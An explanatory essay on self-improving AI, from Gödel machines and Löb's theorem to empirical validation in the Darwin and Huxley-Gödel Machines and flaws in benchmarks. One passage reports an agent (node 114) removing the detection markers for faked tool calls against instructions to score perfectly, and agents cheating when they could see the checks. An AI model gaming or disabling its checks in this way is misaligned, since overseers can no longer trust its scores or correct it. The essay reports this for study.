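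Fallenstein and Soares show where the argument fails. Suppose their agent, which needs a proof in T before it departs from its default action, considers creating a successor that works the same way and has a default at least as good as its own. The successor will take either its default action or another action that it has proved to be at least as good. To approve the successor on this basis, the agent must be able to step from "the successor has proved it" to "it is true" in the second case. If the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem T cannot justify that step.

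Adding an axiom to T stating that whatever T proves, including with this axiom, is true doesn't solve the problem, because by Löb's theorem it makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some time but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed anyway, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. An agent using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button now because it can't trust its later self enough to wait.

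One workaround gives each successor a slightly weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each T₍ₙ₊₁₎ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on down to T₀, for a total of seven rewrites. Starting a billion levels up might allow enough rewrites for a machine's whole life, so the limit is less serious for a Gödel machine than for an agent that runs forever. But no agent in the series can approve an exact copy of itself, and each successor can prove less than the agent it replaces.

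In the other workaround, the indices go up. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements. One such statement is "the AI does not destroy the world up to time *l*, for any *l*", which a computation could check for each *l*. Because the sequence never ends, the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of future rewards into the required form, as long as the agent discounts later rewards and can compute its expected reward at each step. An agent that uses the universal prior can't meet the second condition, because that prior is incomputable.

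They conclude that a Gödel machine has the same problem, and that its strict target theorem creates another. The machine can't prove that its own system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, the searcher might accept any program, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that leaving its code alone would do at least as well as the rewrite.

This argument doesn't hold in some simple cases. Suppose every press yields one unit and A includes the axiom that no cycle can yield more. If the present policy yields half a unit per cycle, switching to a pressing loop now is worth 1,000 units over 1,000 cycles, while waiting even one cycle can yield at most 999.5, whatever the searcher does later. The machine can therefore prove the strict theorem without trusting its prover. But as a participant in *AI reflection problem* remarks about such a lever, the machine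 just jumps to the best strategy without upgrading its proof verifier.

A more modest use of proofs is to establish particular properties of a program. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that one can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. This suits a property such as "never writes outside its own memory", which a builder can state once and check for each modification. Expected reward is much harder to handle this way, because it depends on everything the later versions will do.

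### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Human mathematicians trust their methods without proving them sound, and people often act on unproved mathematical claims. For example, many people rely on RSA encryption, which could be broken by anyone able to find the prime factors of very large numbers quickly. No published method is fast enough on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. A participant in *AI reflection problem* points out that a Gödel machine couldn't justify using RSA, even tentatively, without a proof that it is unbreakable.

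Suppose the machine sends commands to a distant lever, and encrypting them with RSA would use 1 unit of utility but stop a thief from taking 100 units if RSA is secure. A person who thought RSA had a 95 per cent chance of being secure would value encryption at 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 94 units and use it. The machine's expected utility is an average over possible environments, but the mathematics of factoring, on which RSA depends, is the same in all of them, so the average doesn't include a 95 per cent chance that RSA is secure. The builder could add an axiom about how often thieves break RSA, but the machine would have the same problem with a different code.

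The standard axioms of probability don't help here. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. The axioms require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for a reasoner who hasn't calculated it.

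"Logical Induction" proposes treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents is a probability of 10 per cent. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the prices should anticipate them. The main requirement is that no trader can make unlimited profits by following an efficiently computable strategy while risking only a limited amount.

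Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for one large *n* after another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sold a share in each would gain about 40 cents per share on average. The prices have to settle near 10 cents to keep such traders from growing rich without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner whose prices meet the requirement a logical inductor, and they prove that a program can be one.

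Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs. Suppose a logical inductor gives a statement a probability of 0.6 today. On the assumption that its probability for the statement next month will be above 0.9, it should give the statement a probability of at least about 0.9 today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that a logical inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to be biased in any particular direction.

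This trust has to be slightly imprecise. Otherwise, a sentence equivalent to "next month, my probability for this sentence will be below one half" would create a paradox. If the reasoner supposed that next month's probability would be exactly one half, it would have to conclude that the sentence is false, and its probability would fall to zero instead of staying at one half. The theorem avoids this by giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later probabilities. Logical inductors also trust the process that proves theorems for them only in a finitary sense, which avoids a conflict with Gödel's result about consistency.

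A machine that used such probabilities could encrypt its commands, and it could adopt a faster prover because it assigns a high probability to the prover's conclusions. But it would then be rewriting itself based on an estimate, which Schmidhuber's *check()* doesn't accept. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so a machine with 1,000 cycles left may not benefit from them.

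Using probabilities doesn't automatically remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

### Solving one problem would leave the other

A perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would let the machine rely on everything its successors prove, making a faster prover much easier to justify. But the machine still couldn't tell a lever that always gives a reward from one that stops after 100 presses, because every correct proof about press 101 would start from the builder's axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same distinction with a coin toss, whose result no amount of thinking in isolation will reveal.

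True environment axioms wouldn't remove the Löbian obstacle either. If A includes the true axiom that every press pays, everything A proves about the lever may be true, but A can't prove in general that its own theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares's argument for approving a successor makes assumptions about the results of the successor's actions and separately assumes that the successor's proofs are reliable, so a builder could get the assumptions about results right and still lack the one about proofs.

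Each problem can also occur without the other. A machine that replaces all its software with a loop that presses the lever needs a premise about the lever, but it doesn't need to trust later proofs, since there won't be any. Another program might run on an ideal computer with no inputs, and its utility might be the number of primes it writes down by a certain step. Mathematics determines everything that will happen, so Hume's problem doesn't arise, but the program can still have trouble justifying a new prover that will go on to rewrite it.

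The two also differ in what happens when the builder assumes the missing premise. The builder can add "every press pays" to A without creating a contradiction until the lever fails to pay, and the axiom may well be true. But adding "whatever this system proves is true" makes the system inconsistent immediately, however good its other axioms are. The builder can believe that A is sound, but can't consistently add an axiom to A saying that the whole system, including that axiom, is sound.

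In the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, the case for proof is that it keeps small risks from accumulating. If each of 100 rewrites had an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Proofs add no such risk at each step as long as their axioms are true, so all the risk is in the axioms, which include the builder's beliefs about both the world and mathematics.

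Even the belief about mathematics rests partly on experience. People trust ZFC partly because mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. A consistency proof from stronger axioms would only raise the same question about those axioms. So when the builder trusts that the next theorem won't contradict the earlier ones, the builder is partly generalizing from theorems people have already proved.

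## Can tested experience replace proof?

If people trust proofs partly because of experience, a machine might skip the proofs and accept a change to its code because the change did well when tried, an approach called empirical validation. Bas Steunebrink, who was building a Gödel machine in 2013, had come to prefer this approach by 2016. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, reproduces his grant abstract, which lists three objections to proof. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the world inaccurately and incompletely. Because of Löb's theorem, machines that rely on proof gradually lose trust in their successors. Finding a nontrivial change that is provably good takes "either tremendous foresight or intractable search".

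The complaint about idealised assumptions is a practical version of the builder's problem with environment axioms. Steunebrink told Kumar that designers can't foresee which environments a machine will end up in, so a proof about a controlled environment may not hold in the next one.

The search for a proof would be hard even with true axioms. Suppose a programmer considers giving an AI coding assistant a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect depends on the underlying model's training and on the task, and that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the assistant in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let us prove whether the tool would help, but the programmer can try it on 50 tasks and count the successes.

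Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, add that researchers studying self-improvement usually start with an agent and a candidate change and ask whether the agent can prove the change beneficial, without considering where the change came from. They also doubt that proof makes such machines safe, since a machine might perfectly optimise itself for a flawed utility function. Wei Dai made the same complaint in 2004 about the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber invented.

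### Undoing changes that didn't pay

Schmidhuber worked on empirical validation before he turned to proof. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes its own policy, including the part that makes the changes. From time to time the learner runs the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that have not been followed by a faster rate of reward.

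Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to step *t*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on up to *v*ₖ be the times of the changes still in force. The algorithm requires that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

The average reward per step since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the earliest change must be higher than the average over the system's whole life. If this condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

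Suppose a machine earns 500 units in its first 1,000 steps, makes a change, earns 700 in the next 1,000, makes another change and earns 600 in the 1,000 after that. At step 3,000 it has averaged 0.6 units per step over its whole life, 0.65 since the earlier change and 0.6 since the later one. The later change breaks the condition, so the algorithm undoes it. It keeps the earlier one because 0.65 is more than 0.6.

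A change gets credit for everything that follows it, including the benefits of later changes that it made possible. This suits a machine that learns how to learn, since an early improvement to its learning method may bring no benefit until later. Each change also counts as useful only until the next check.

But the machine runs only once, so it can't compare its reward with what it would have earned without the later change. Perhaps the lever was wearing out, and without that change the machine would have earned only 500 units in the last 1,000 steps. The algorithm would then have undone a helpful change. If the lever had started yielding more reward for unrelated reasons, the algorithm would have kept a useless change. Schmidhuber's 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* describes learning as "inductive inference from non-repeatable experiences" and presents the method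 as a way to exploit "benign" environments. A record of faster reward can't establish that the environment will stay benign.

### Small changes on probation

In 2016, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed experience-based AI, or EXPAI, as the alternative. An EXPAI system starts from a small "seed" of code and grows by adding tiny pieces of knowledge called granules. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of slides for a safety workshop, Steunebrink (2017) requires each change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system makes a change without first reasoning about it, then phases it in if experience supports it and drops it otherwise.

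Such a system might add a granule that predicts a payment after each press of the lever. The granule would have little influence at first and more after 50 correct predictions. Once the lever jammed, the granule's rating would fall and the system would go back to its older knowledge, which it had kept when it added the granule. A Gödel machine that had replaced all its software with a pressing loop would no longer have that older knowledge.

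Steunebrink calls the result a backward-looking "proof" of self-improvement. His quotation marks are appropriate, because a good rating records what a granule has done, while the system needs to predict what it will do. He names one working example, AERA, but he is mainly interested in teaching. He compares an EXPAI system to a child and wants people to test it under pressure as it grows, so that most of the responsibility moves from its programmers to its teachers.

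### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues published in May 2025, applies empirical validation to programs built around large language models. It is named partly after Schmidhuber's design, but it replaces his proofs with test scores and keeps many variants at once, an idea taken from evolution.

Each variant is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The machine rewrites only the Python code, which includes the agent's instructions, tools and workflow. It doesn't change the language model or the procedure that decides which agents to keep and which to modify. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite those too.

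The initial agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. To produce a new agent, the system gives the log of a failed task to OpenAI's o1 model, which proposes one general improvement as a feature request. The agent then implements the request in its own code. Because the tests also measure code editing, Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that does better on them to be better at modifying itself, which they call a key assumption.

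A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main experiment about half of the new agents met this condition. Scores matter when the system chooses the next parent. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.047 if it solves a fifth, so the better agent is over ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of producing strong descendants. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A Gödel machine could have made such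 a change only after proving that the later gains would outweigh the loss.

The scores come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem from an open-source Python project. An agent passes a task if its repair satisfies tests it hasn't seen. Polyglot has 225 shorter exercises in several programming languages. Because full tests are expensive, each new agent first tries 10 SWE-bench tasks and then, if it can still edit code, another 50. Only an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks in the top two goes on to 200 tasks.

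Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each benchmark. They also ran three restricted versions as controls:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

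The agents found sensible improvements, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before another model picks the best. But the control in which the initial agent makes every change gained 19 of the full system's 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain didn't require agents to become better at improving agents. The full system's run cost about $22,000, and that control's cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, where each version tried 50 tasks, the gap between 38 and 28 per cent is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck is a less likely explanation, but repeated runs of the controls would make the comparison much stronger.

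In a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score without doing the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues had the system work on this fault for 150 iterations. To detect imaginary calls, they added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked the model's own text for markers, since any found there had to be imitations. That agent, node 114, removed the logging of the markers, against instructions, and scored 2.0 out of 2.0, although the model could still invent tool calls undetected. Another agent, node 96, scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault.

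The agent that had disabled the detector therefore scored higher on the test than the one that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues found this by reading the code. They had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, because the agents cheated more often when these functions were visible.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents mainly by their own scores, but an agent that solves many tasks may still be poor at producing better agents. In October 2025 Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, published the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it rewrites the code around a fixed language model. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, it rates an agent by the collective results of its descendants,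 a measure called clade metaproductivity. A clade, in the biologist Julian Huxley's usage, is an ancestor and all its descendants.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such systems, reports a proof by Wang and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true value covers descendants that don't exist yet, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from existing descendants.

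Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how the estimate works. The system adds up the tasks that an agent and its existing descendants have solved, *s*, and those they have failed, *f*. It then draws a random number from a probability distribution with the average

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one agent solved 30 of 50 tasks, but its two children solved only 10 of 50 each. Its clade has solved 50 of 150, which gives an average of 0.34. Another agent solved only 25 of 50, but its children solved 35 and 36. Its average is 0.64, so the system will probably choose it, although its own score is lower.

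The formula is Laplace's rule again. A Gödel machine could use it only if its builder put the constant-chance axiom into A. Here that assumption is part of the sampling rule, so it guides the search but isn't used to prove anything. The assumption is plainly false of a clade, because the members differ in ability, but the sampling rule can still be useful.

With GPT-5-mini, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved 61.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that this beat the best human-designed agent using the same model. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent beat earlier self-improving systems with between a sixth and a half of the computing power. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, it solved 40 per cent of the tasks that don't also appear in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the drop from 61.4 per cent may reflect harder tasks, but the lower figure is the fairer guide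 to problems outside the benchmark that shaped the agent.

Later systems changed how agents choose their modifications. Liu and colleagues published the Mendel Gödel Machine in August 2026. Earlier systems based each change on one failed task, but this one can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose one failed task depends on components 1 to 10 of an agent and another on components 6 to 15. If both failures have the same cause, it must be among components 6 to 10, which leaves five components to check instead of ten. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely, assuming that the comparison is sound and the perfect program never changes. They also report that changes to the code surrounding the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent, and that another model,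 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9 per cent with the same code.

In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience with one another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can rewrite any part of itself.

### How often does luck pick the winner?

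None of these systems avoids Hume's problem. A system that selects a rewrite because it solved more of the tested tasks is inferring that the rewrite will also do better on tasks it hasn't tried. That inference may be wrong because the score was lucky, though statistics can account for much of that risk.

Suppose a rewrite solves 100 of 200 tasks and its predecessor solved 80. If the two were equally able, each with a 45 per cent chance of solving any task independently of the others, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 10 tasks. The rewrite's lead of 20 is two standard deviations, and luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 2 per cent of the time.

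This looks like good evidence, but a self-improving system tests many rewrites. If 80 rewrites are all exactly as able as their predecessors, and the system compares each one independently, the chance of at least one such false win is

$$1-(1-0.022)^{80} \approx 0.83$$

So a system that adopted any rewrite with a lead of 20 tasks would probably adopt at least one that was no improvement, and record it as a gain of ten percentage points.

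The usual correction is to demand a larger lead. To keep the chance of any false win among 80 rewrites to about 5 per cent, the system should require a lead of about 32 tasks out of 200. A lead of ten percentage points would meet that standard only on a test of about 520 tasks, slightly more than SWE-bench Verified contains. Another method, which requires less testing, is to retest each apparent winner on 200 fresh tasks. The chance that any of the 80 would lead by 20 tasks both times by luck is about 4 per cent.

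The Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, is too large to be luck, since on 200 tasks it would be a lead of about six standard deviations. But an agent chosen for having the highest score tends to have been lucky as well as able. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks that the system used to select it, but only 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark when Zhang and colleagues tested it. The initial agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, but we should expect a drop when a system selects its winner and measures it on the same tasks.

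### What if future tasks are different?

The 2 per cent calculation depends on the assumption that the tested tasks are typical of those the rewrite will face, and even a perfect correction for luck wouldn't remove that assumption. If someone draws 200 tasks at random from a pool of 500, the result is good evidence about the other 300. But the tasks an agent will receive next year aren't in any pool yet, so nobody can sample them at random. To apply the score to them, the builder has to assume they will resemble the tested ones in whatever affects the agent's success.

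Researchers can check part of this assumption by changing the test. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced the model it had evolved with by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With this newer model, the initial agent solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 per cent. The evolved agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2. These results are impressive because the system had selected its changes under other conditions.

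The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the model it had evolved with, it solved 33.3 per cent of Polyglot, compared with 32.0 for the initial agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8 and 35.6. Each gap is about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count these as improvements that transfer, but gaps this small are weak evidence of any improvement. Changes that more than doubled the score with one model made almost no difference with two others, and nobody could have learned this from the original scores.

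SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely trusted test can mislead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent), about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

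In 49 of the audited tasks the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing program take account of type annotations in Python code. The tests import a function named *get_annotation*, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks the tests were too wide. One task description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check repairs to two other faults.

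OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers, since the tasks come from public projects and models train on public code. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called *edit_only*, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

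A rewrite might tell an agent to try to recall how the project's developers fixed the problem. This might give the agent a large and repeatable lead on SWE-bench. Retesting on fresh tasks from the same benchmark would confirm the lead, because every task there is an old problem with a public answer. But the rewrite wouldn't help a user with a new bug that nobody has fixed yet, and unsolved problems are the ones people most want help with.

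The audit doesn't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine improved in this way. Its initial and final agents used the same language model, so any memorised answers were available to both, and its success on Polyglot suggests that it learned something more general. A remaining concern is that the o1 model that proposed the changes could read the benchmark's private tests, although the agents couldn't while solving tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and saw no sign of answers fitted to particular tests.

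OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro for flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Can later evidence correct the mistakes?

A defender of testing can reply that this history shows the method working. OpenAI trusted a benchmark, found evidence against it and stopped using it. No one had to prove from the old benchmark that a new one would be better. The Gödel machine with the fixed-rate axiom couldn't correct itself this way, no matter how often the lever missed.

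The best argument for empirical validation is that it allows a system to recover from errors. Like Reichenbach's wager, this argument requires neither an answer to Hume nor a guarantee that the next step will succeed. The success-story algorithm can undo a change at any later check. An EXPAI system can lower a granule's rating, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an earlier agent in its archive if that agent's descendants perform badly. Testing also reduces the difficulty with Löb's theorem, since a system can accept a successor on its test record without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound.

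In the audit example, though, people corrected the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its benchmark, and it could not have learned from its scores alone that the tests were flawed. Node 114 is a worse case because its change removed the evidence that would have counted against it, much as a Gödel machine with a false axiom might delete its check for missed payments.

Correction also comes too late for some mistakes. Once a machine has pressed the trap lever, undoing the change to its code won't turn the reward back on. An EXPAI system can reverse its changes by restoring its earlier software, but it can't restore the earlier state of the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine could tolerate many broken agents because they ran in isolated sandboxes, on copies of software projects that nobody depended on. After each failure, the next agent started with a fresh copy, but a machine with a single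 life can't start over.

Tests are especially likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose a rewrite irreversibly destroys a user's data on one task in 1,000. It has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of getting through a 200-task test without doing so. If the system then uses the rewrite for 10,000 real tasks, we should expect about ten disasters. A longer test would help, but ruling out much rarer harms would require a test far longer than the rewrite's useful life. A proof that the agent never deletes files outside its own workspace would cover every task, as long as the proof's axioms about the computer were true.

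A machine could try dangerous actions in a simulation first, and Steunebrink's slides list "simulation before commitment" among the requirements for EXPAI. But a simulated lever will shut off the reward only if the simulation's builder thought of such traps or the machine has learned about them from experience it survived. A builder who relies on the simulation therefore makes the same kind of assumption about the environment as one who writes axioms.

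Steunebrink accepts that correction has a time limit. He wants a system's values to become stable before it is powerful enough to stop people from switching it off, a point he calls the "deadline of control". Until then, its teachers can observe a bad change and reverse it. They would have to judge whether the teaching was complete from the system's behaviour during that period. If they were wrong about how it would behave afterwards, they might find out too late to correct it.
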